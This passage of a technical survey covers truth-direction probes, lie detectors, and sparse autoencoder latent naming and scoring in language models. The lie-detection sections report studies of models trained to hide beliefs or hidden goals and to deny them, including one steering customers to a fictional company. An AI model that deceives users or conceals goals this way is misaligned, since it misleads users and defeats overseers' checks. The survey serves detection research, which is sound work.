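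*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found both cases in Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones, but up to layer 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two were about equal. In the middle layers, $t_G$ accounted for more of the variation than $t_P$, and the probe began to work on negated statements too.

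Training can also change which direction dominates. *Represented but misread* applied probes for simple statements to negated ones in two base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The probes separated true from false with the wrong sign, although new probes could decode the truth of the negated statements perfectly. After the models were fine-tuned, the simple-statement probes had the right sign.

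Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate $t_G$. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it once, on Qwen3-32B, and tested it on 200 new statements inside each of 15 models. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, but at a threshold with 1% false alarms, the median detection rate was only 50%.

### What would make a truth direction a belief

An accurate truth direction might still not be what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria:

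- **Accuracy:** the representation is right about subjects on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence:** its values fit together, so that, for example, a statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1.
- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the representation affects what the model does.

Researchers can test a linear probe for accuracy, coherence and uniformity by choosing suitable statements, but they can't test it for use this way. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be roughly coherent. Uniformity comes in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein value it because if a representation worked the same way across all subjects, researchers could check a probe on some subjects and then apply it to subjects they can't check.

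A feature for "a person would say this is true" could do well on all four criteria. It is accurate wherever people are right, it can be as coherent as people are, it applies to every subject, and a model can use it to predict human text. The best tests therefore use statements that people misjudge and whose truth or falsity the researcher knows.

### New subjects, mistaken users and false personas

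In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. They then asked the model science questions, and asked again after a user had claimed expertise and given an answer. Sometimes the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the user. The probes detected this with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

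A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists, but the researchers found it only by including labelled examples of the model giving in to users. This direction probably doesn't meet the criterion of use, because steering the model along it made its answers slightly worse. Training a base model to be a chat assistant also seems to affect transfer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these false answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model.

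Transfer also depends on how much work it takes to judge whether a statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on counting statements about two cities scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), negation and a change of text collection caused probes to fail on medical questions, but switching between formal and informal language mostly did not.

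von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They wanted to know whether a probe would follow the facts, as the ordinary assistant reports them, or the character's beliefs. At first, the true answers came with the ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones with the character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both answers after the character prompt. In a separate test, they made correct answers break a formatting rule. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

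These are the AUROCs for five of the linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
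| The researchers' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The four older probes strongly preferred the wrong answer when it followed the formatting rule, so they had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction to answer falsely, which separated truth from following instructions, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because none of them appeared in the training data.

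On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 on the characters. Something other than the three nuisances in those tests must have caused the low score, and it might also cause errors in the new probe on other data.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

A lie detector has to compare what a model says with what it believes, so researchers need to know the model's belief to test the detector. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hide beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. One model believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

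Detectors that worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a "Did you lie?" probe. Part of the drop came from thresholds that no longer fitted, but the AUROCs also fell, from 0.91 and 0.87 respectively to 0.75 for both. Cooney and colleagues also corrected the threshold in an influential earlier study of deception probes, which lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%.

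A probe can also seem to detect lies when it is only responding to their wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. Classifying replies only by whether they denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, without using activations. The researchers therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama that all read "I do not know the answer." Directions built from honest and deceptive role-play distinguished these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did.

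They then built a direction from the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the test controls for the reply's wording but not the question's topic.

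More varied training data have produced much better results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations. In most of them, a reader can tell from the text whether the model's last statement is false, for example because it contradicts something earlier. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nobody could detect from the text. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

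Probes made from small transformers had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues. Linear probes also did well in some settings. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, every type of probe scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

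Christiano and colleagues doubted this strategy of training a probe on cases people can check and hoping it generalises to cases they can't. The results are strong evidence that it can work. They don't rule out a human simulator, because the researchers still knew the right answer in every test, either from building the model or from ordinary sources. It is also unclear whether the probes do better than simply asking the model. On the hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the best-studied probe and 0.913 for a measure of how likely the model was to admit lying rather than deny it.

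For one of the eight models, it is also unclear whose belief a probe should detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false alarm rate. With free users, the model behaved normally and made the same denials, but the probe caught only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may not believe it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe was right both times, and what the model believes depends on the character it adopts, even though its weights are the same.

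## Sparse dictionary features and the names given to them

A probe can find only a concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary entries, or latents, without labels, so researchers can use it to find concepts they weren't looking for. But researchers depend heavily on the names they give the latents afterwards.

### How a latent gets its name

Individual neurons are often hard to name because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. If any one text involves only a few concepts, it may be possible to work out from the activations which ones they are. In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder turns the activations $x$ into latent activations $z_1, \dots,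 z_m$, and a decoder uses these to rebuild $x$:

$$z = \max(0,\ Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_m d_m + b'.$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, the dictionary entry for latent $j$. Training adjusts the directions and the encoder's weights $W$ to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + \dots + z_m).$$

The first part of the loss measures reconstruction error, and the penalty $\lambda$ on activity keeps most latents at zero on any given input. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents. Neither version includes human concepts, but researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of the activations will use concepts that people have words for.

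Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical naming procedure. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the 2,304 activations of one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each of 200 random latents, they collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description. They then assembled 50 texts that activated the latent to varying degrees and 50 random ones that didn't. Using only the description, a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini predicted which of these texts would activate the latent. Its average accuracy across latents was 0.90 for one standard type of autoencoder.

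*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The naming procedure assumes this one-to-one match by giving each latent one description. It also assumes a monotone match, because it bases the name on the strongest activations, and the name fits weaker ones only if they involve the same concept to a lesser degree. The test set includes weaker activations, but the test only checks whether the latent is on or off.

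This test set is lenient towards names that are too broad, as were the similar samples that Oikarinen and colleagues examined. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of texts and a latent responds to only half of those. About 0.5% of the texts that don't activate the latent then contain the concept, so a random sample of 50 would include 0.25 such texts on average. A judge who applied the concept's name perfectly would score 99.75%, even though the latent misses half the texts that the name describes.

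### Absorption and splitting

Latents do miss instances, and the training objective gives them a reason to. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents for the first letter of a word, a concept with labels that nobody disputes. Suppose that out of every 100 words, 25 start with S, and 5 of those are the word "short". The network has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. An autoencoder can represent the words perfectly in two ways:

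| Word | One latent per concept: "starts with S", "short" | Absorption: "starts with S", "short" |
|---|---|---|
| small | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| short | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| dog | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last column, the dictionary entry for "short" points halfway between the two original directions, so this one latent also supplies the information about the first letter, which would otherwise need a second latent. The average activity per word falls from 0.30 to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy, so this solution incurs a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. When they simulated features with these frequencies, the autoencoder learned the absorbed version, but it learned one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently.

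Precision is the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's instances that activate it. The "starts with S" latent is now active on 20 of the 25 words that start with S and on no other words, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. If other common words get their own latents, and these take over 15 of the 25 words in total, recall falls to 40% while precision stays at 100%. The name still looks right because every top-activating example starts with S.

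Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81. With perfect precision, that score would mean a recall of 68%. The latent was inactive on "short", and a latent for that word was active instead, although a linear probe could identify the word's first letter and the model could spell it. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. An ablation experiment confirmed that the model relied on this contribution.

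The "starts with S" latent fails condition D1 of concept alignment, which requires a feature to stay the same as long as its concept does. Changing "small" to "short" keeps the same first letter but switches the latent off. An accurate name would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", and the top-activating examples are not enough to complete that list.

The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes their place. Making autoencoders less sparse didn't solve the problem. The sparsest ones tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while the least sparse tended to have latents with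 low precision and high recall.

Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption, which leaves a latent that no ordinary name fits. In another Gemma autoencoder, one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". The name "starts with L" is too broad for either latent, and each alone has low recall for it. But a narrower name fits each of them, and a small probe that uses both recovers the broader concept. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by checking whether adding a latent to such a probe raises its F1 score by more than 0.03.

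Absorption can also be gradual. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a soft form in which a general latent weakens as a more specific one strengthens. An image with clearer evidence of a tennis racket might then activate the "tennis" latent less, which breaks the monotone link between evidence and activation even though the latent never switches off. The researchers found that both forms of absorption systematically damaged the relations between general and specific latents in autoencoders trained on images.

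The same pressure can merge concepts that often occur together. If half of the restaurant reviews praise the service, half praise the food, and the two verdicts agree 90% of the time, then an autoencoder with one latent for each verdict has an average of 1 active latent per review. With a third latent, it can use one for "both good", one for "only the service was good" and one for "only the food was good". The average then falls to 0.55, and the total activity falls from 1 to 0.74. The "both good" latent is never active when the service was bad, and it is active on 90% of the reviews that praise the service. It has the same precision and recall for food as for service, so these scores give no reason to name it after one rather than the other.

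### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, offer a vocabulary for these mismatches. They treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. Several latents together form a unit, which counts as active only when all of them are. A unit can then match a concept in three increasingly demanding ways:

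- **Detection:** the unit is active on every input that has the concept, and possibly on others too.
- **Separation:** within the data, the unit is active on exactly the inputs that have the concept.
- **Approximation:** the match holds, up to a stated error, over the whole space of possible activations, including regions where there are no data.

The absorbed "starts with S" latent fails even at detection. In a collection where food and service were always both good or both bad, the "both good" latent would perfectly separate good service from bad, and good food from bad. Whether it approximates either concept depends on how it responds to activations absent from that collection, and anyone who relies on its name needs to know how it responds to them.

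Their theorems describe which concepts latents can separate. With the standard encoder, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can separate a concept only if the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) around the concept's examples doesn't touch the smallest convex region around all the others. Suppose sentiment lies on a line, with complaints at 0, lukewarm reviews at 0.5 and raves at 1. No single latent can separate "lukewarm", because those reviews lie between the others. Two latents can do it together, one active above 0.25 and the other below 0.75, because only lukewarm reviews activate both. No single latent or combination of this kind can separate "strong opinion", which covers both ends of the line, because anything active at both 0 and 1 is also active in between. The theorems don't show that training will find suitable latents.

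Naming a latent and finding a latent for a concept can also give different answers. In one example, three latents are active on every picture of a tiger, but one of them is also active on cars. Someone looking for a tiger latent might choose that one, while someone naming it from its active inputs would have to call it "tiger or car".

### Good scores from random networks

Training should affect whether a network's latents have convincing names. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the main test, a language model used each description to judge whether the words marked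 in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, and scores fell close to chance. This suggests that the random networks did well because they preserve the identity of words. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the sparse pattern $z$, so an autoencoder can still find it.

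Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each latent, and found a difference between random and trained networks that the scores did not reflect. Latents usually responded to one or a few words in the random networks, but to a wider range in the later layers of the trained networks. Some of the latents that responded to varied words were still easy to describe.

Some descriptions of latents from random networks give them a meaning they lack. One latent responded to the word "papers" and was described as referring to written documents, but the text that activated it most strongly was about abrasive papers. Another was described as representing people or entities with authority over something, but its top examples were Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The correct name "the letters 'Stark'" would have made clear how little this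 latent had to do with anything the network had learned.

### Good scores from random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first tested whether autoencoders can recover features that are known to exist. They made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and trained four types of autoencoder on them with the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

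The experiments on Gemma-2-2B compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. In the first, the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, they could change freely, but the encoder's weights stayed random. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder. The last two columns show how accurately a probe could classify texts by concepts such as sentiment or profession, using only the most relevant latents. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on this task.

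| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% |
| Directions near random start | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% |
| Directions fixed at random | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% |

The fully trained autoencoder is better in every column, but by less than one might expect. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The autoencoder whose directions stayed near their random starting points scored 0.88 for its descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one, and did as well as the fully trained one in a test of editing facts. Across two models and three layers, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better one-latent probes in only 21.

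These baselines differ in how directly they test names. A latent's description depends on when it is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained in two of the three baselines. Training can also change the near-random directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with the direction training moves it towards, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The baseline with a random encoder tests naming most directly, and only about 30% of its latents had description scores above 0.7, so the scores do partly reflect what training contributes. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than of sparse autoencoders, and recommend reporting such baselines for any new design.

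### Comparison with probes for known concepts

If latents correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should make those concepts easier to learn from limited or messy data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on the latents of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and another directly on the model's activations, then compared them under little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. According to a summary by Peng, Movva and colleagues, the classifier trained on latents did not outperform the direct one in the settings they describe.

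Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original. That explains why latents do no better than the original when data are plentiful. It doesn't fully explain why they also show no gain when data are scarce, because a more convenient form can then make up for some of the lost information. That lack of gain is evidence that the latents don't isolate these concepts particularly well. Chanin and colleagues found the same for first letters, where none of the autoencoders they tested matched an ordinary probe.

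In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 training sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also correlate two concepts, for example by adding more sentences that were both positive and about science. They then trained several kinds of autoencoder, and ordinary linear probes, on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

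For each concept, the researchers found the single feature that correlated best with it. Probes did clearly better than autoencoders until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. One of the best types of autoencoder by this measure was trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, and it also stayed consistent when two concepts were perfectly correlated.

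To explain the low correlations, they measured disentanglement, which is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept, and completeness, which is high if each concept depends on only one feature. Let $R_{ij}$ be feature $i$'s share of the importance for predicting concept $j$. Completeness is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log R_{ij}.$$

If the base of the logarithm is the number of features, $C_j$ runs from 0 to 1. With 100 latents, a concept that depends on one of them has a completeness of 1, and a concept spread evenly over ten has a completeness of 0.5, though all ten may still be perfectly disentangled. The researchers found roughly this pattern, with high disentanglement and low completeness. Probe accuracy generally levelled off at about 10 latents.

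High disentanglement doesn't establish D1, because the measure covers only the four labelled concepts. Even among those four, it predicted control poorly. Increasing the best latent for one concept often changed several of the others in the model's output, although the effects of different latents hardly interacted. Mueller and colleagues conclude that correlational measures can't establish that a feature controls only one concept, and that people who already know which concept they want should use a supervised method.

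A latent's activation can also change when the meaning of a text doesn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Aaron Li and others, which found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can manipulate the concepts an autoencoder appears to represent. Testing on random texts won't reveal this problem, because they don't include inputs designed to manipulate the latent.

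### Different latents from different runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that this happens even when the autoencoders differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. A latent named in one run may have no counterpart in another, so a list of latents can't simply be a list of the network's concepts. Two theories from 2026 offer different explanations for the variation.

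Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts lie along curved surfaces, or manifolds, instead of single directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour, as well as the known circle for days of the week. An autoencoder captures such a shape if a small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it. It can instead tile the shape, with each latent active only on a small stretch.

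Suppose a model represents temperature along a curve. One run might produce latents that peak at 0, 20 and 40 °C, and another might produce latents that peak at 10, 30 and 50 °C. Both sets can describe the curve equally well, but no latent in one matches a latent in the other. None of the latents is monotone in temperature either, since one that peaks at 20 °C falls again above it. Its top-activating examples would suggest the name "about 20 °C", which is accurate but doesn't show that the latent is part of a temperature scale.

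In simulations with known curves, Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders captured the curves best at an intermediate sparsity, with about four latents active per input. When more latents were active, many redundant latents shared a curve and responded to overlapping parts of it, which they call dilution. They report that real autoencoders mix capture and tiling in this fragmented way. They therefore search for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and interpret the group. This resembles block-wise alignment, where one name applies to a block of features.

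Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend single directions. They assume that a model builds its representation of every text from a fixed set of $M$ atoms, using at most $K$ at a time:

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M.$$

They prove that if the texts use the atoms in sufficiently varied combinations, this description is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly needs at least $2K$ entries for some texts. They also prove that an autoencoder with too few latents will approximately recover the most common atoms if its sparsity is suitable and its reconstruction is close to the best possible. Larger autoencoders should keep those atoms and add rarer ones. On this theory, much of the variation between autoencoders arises because each finds a different part of the same set of atoms.

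The theory was tested on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with 0–15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. The theory also predicts that general features lost to more specific ones should return in larger autoencoders. Some did, and for the three hierarchies tested (prefixes, geography and species), recovery was best in autoencoders with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

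That last result seems to conflict with the finding that absorption gets worse as autoencoders grow. The choice of sparsity may explain part of the difference. In the example with "short", absorbing the first letter doesn't help an autoencoder that can use two latents per word, but it is the only way to represent the word exactly with a single latent. Nobody knows how many latents per input are right for a real network. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with known atoms, and three types of autoencoder still missed most of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those autoencoders left about 30% of the variance unexplained even though perfect reconstruction was possible. But it means ordinary training may not meet the theorem's conditions.

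The theory makes it more plausible that some latents reflect the network rather than an accident of training, but it doesn't determine what to call them. Its proof of recovery requires texts in which each of two unrelated atoms occurs without the other, so it gives no way to separate service from food if the two always vary together. A latent that combines them could recur in every run, and researchers could give it the same wrong name each time.

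### Looking for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the disappointing comparisons with probes all involved concepts the researchers knew in advance. A probe, or a direct question to a language model, will usually do better than an autoencoder at detecting whether a text mentions dogs. But neither can tell a researcher which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline, because the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts to test. An autoencoder can supply a long list of candidates. For news headlines, the list included protest, economic inequality and direct requests. For speeches in the US Congress, it included criticism of Congress for failing to act. These concepts may be familiar, and are unknown only in that nobody could have specified them beforehand. They add that autoencoders have recently done better on some tasks with known concepts too.

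A wrong name does less harm when researchers use a latent only to find a hypothesis, which they then test without it. If a latent named "surprise" leads them to suspect that surprise makes people click, they can have people label new headlines for surprise and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. If the name was wrong, the prediction will probably fail.

Peng, Movva and colleagues also recommend autoencoders for auditing models and explaining their answers. Those claims are about the network's own latents, so researchers can't use the safeguard of replacing a latent with human labels. They have to test whether the latent responds to the named concept and nothing else, and whether the network uses it. Failing to find a latent is also weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. An auditor who finds no latent for deception may have too small a dictionary, or the concept may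 be spread over many latents with other names.

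## Scoring learned concepts against human labels and human judgement

Anyone who relies on a feature's name needs to know whether the feature responds to the named concept and to nothing else. Researchers have proposed many scores meant to measure this with a single number. Most compare the feature with human labels, and some measure how well people can predict when the feature will be active. The scores can differ for the same feature because each reaches its maximum for a different kind of mapping between features and concepts.

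### What each score rewards

| Score | Calculation | What gets full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Share of inputs on which the feature, after a cut-off, agrees with the label | Any feature that always falls on the right side of the cut-off |
| Linear DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness) | Predict all concepts from all features with a linear formula, then check how many concepts each feature's weights serve | Accurate predictions in which each feature serves one concept |
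| Mutual information gap | For each concept, the information in the best feature minus that in the second best, as a share of the concept's entropy | One feature that determines the concept, while the others contain nothing about it |
| Interventional robustness | Hold one concept fixed, change the others, and record how far the feature moves | A feature that depends on one concept, in any way at all |
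| Rank correlation | Compare the sizes of changes in the concept with the sizes of the resulting changes in the feature | A feature that changes more whenever the concept changes more |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Inputs with both the activation and the concept, divided by inputs with either | A feature that is active exactly where the concept is present |

Concept accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. If 1% of reviews mention parking, a feature that is never active has an accuracy of 99% for "parking" and an IoU of 0. The mutual information gap and interventional robustness ignore the order of a concept's values, so a feature that takes the values 3, 0, 4, 1, 2 at five increasing levels of sentiment can get a perfect score on both. The gap also penalises harmless duplicate features. A network with one temperature feature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit has a gap of zero for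 temperature, although concept alignment allows both features.

Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the two conditions of concept alignment separately, using interventional robustness for dependence on a single concept and rank correlation for monotonicity. Their rank correlation is stricter than monotonicity because it compares distances. Suppose a feature has the values 0, 1, 2 and 10 at four levels of a concept. It always rises, but it changes by 8 between the third and fourth levels and by only 2 between the first and third, so it scores 0.78 instead of 1. Linear DCI also undervalues curved monotone maps, as its advocates acknowledge.

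### Four scores for one mixed feature

The scores can also differ on which feature is faulty. For example, a network might have a mixed "service" feature, $z_1 = T + 0.5N$, and a pure "food" feature, $z_2 = N$, where $T$ and $N$ are the verdicts on service and food, and all four combinations of verdicts are equally common.

| Score | "Service" feature, $T + 0.5N$ | "Food" feature, $N$ |
|---|---|---|
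| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Linear DCI (disentanglement) | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information gap for the named concept | 1 | 0 |
| Largest shift when other concepts change (0 is best) | 0.25 | 0 |

Concept accuracy finds nothing wrong, because cut-offs at 0.75 and 0.5 recover both verdicts. For linear DCI, we first rescale the features to run from 0 to 1, so that $z_1$ becomes $z'_1 = z_1/1.5$. The formulas that predict the concepts are then

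$$T = 1.5z'_1 - 0.5z_2, \qquad N = z_2.$$

The "service" feature appears only in the formula for service, so its disentanglement is 1. The "food" feature has a weight of 0.5 for service and 1 for food. These are shares of one third and two thirds, so its disentanglement is $1 + \tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 = 0.08$. In practice researchers add a small penalty on the weights, which changes these numbers slightly. The average of 0.54 correctly indicates a problem, but the pure "food" feature gets the low score because the regression uses it to subtract the food from the mixed "service" feature.

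The mutual information gap is misleading in a similar way. Only $z_1$ contains information about service, so the gap for service is perfect. Each feature alone determines the verdict on food, so the gap for food is zero. Of the four scores, only the shift under intervention identifies the mixed feature. If service is fixed at 0 and food varies freely, the average of $z_1$ is 0.25, and setting the food to good or bad moves it up or down by 0.25. Computing this shift requires inputs in which someone can change the food alone, which collected reviews rarely provide.

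### Sanity checks for neuron names

Overlap scores are the usual choice for naming single neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues show how they can differ with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The table uses precision and recall in the same sense as for latents. (The paper swaps the two names, because it treats the activation as the thing to predict.)

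| Candidate name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, precision alone cannot distinguish the label "pet" from the broader label "animal", and recall alone cannot distinguish it from the narrower labels "dog" and "cat". Many studies show people the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether the proposed name fits. This measures only precision, though the studies often don't call it that.

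The researchers applied the same idea to 18 scores. Deleting half of a concept's positive labels makes the concept too narrow, and doubling them with random false ones makes it too broad, so a good score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on neurons and linear probes in image and language models, and counted how often the score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results:

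| Score | Falls when labels are deleted | Falls when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 64% | 49% |
| Correlation on top-activating and random inputs | 88% | 60% |

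Only the first five of the 18 scores passed. Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 of 10,000 inputs and matches its concept perfectly. Doubling the number of inputs labelled with the concept adds 5 errors, which lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9995 but IoU from 1 to 0.5. The choice of score matters a great deal for sparse autoencoder latents, because they are meant to be active this rarely.

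Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each score ranked correct names above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation did best, at 0.88. Spearman's rank correlation got only 0.09, although it is the natural measure of a monotone relationship. When a concept is absent from almost every input, the ranks mostly reflect small differences among inputs that lack it.

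The researchers describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that the tests change labels at random, whereas a wrong name usually comes from a concept correlated with the right one. If half the reviews praise the service and the verdicts on food and service agree 90% of the time, a feature that tracks only service still has a correlation of 0.8 with the verdict on food.

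### Concept leakage

Concept accuracy is the usual score for concept-bottleneck models, networks that first predict labelled concepts and then predict a final label from them. For example, a network that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy might first estimate the tumour's grade. People can see which concepts led to a recommendation and correct any that are wrong.

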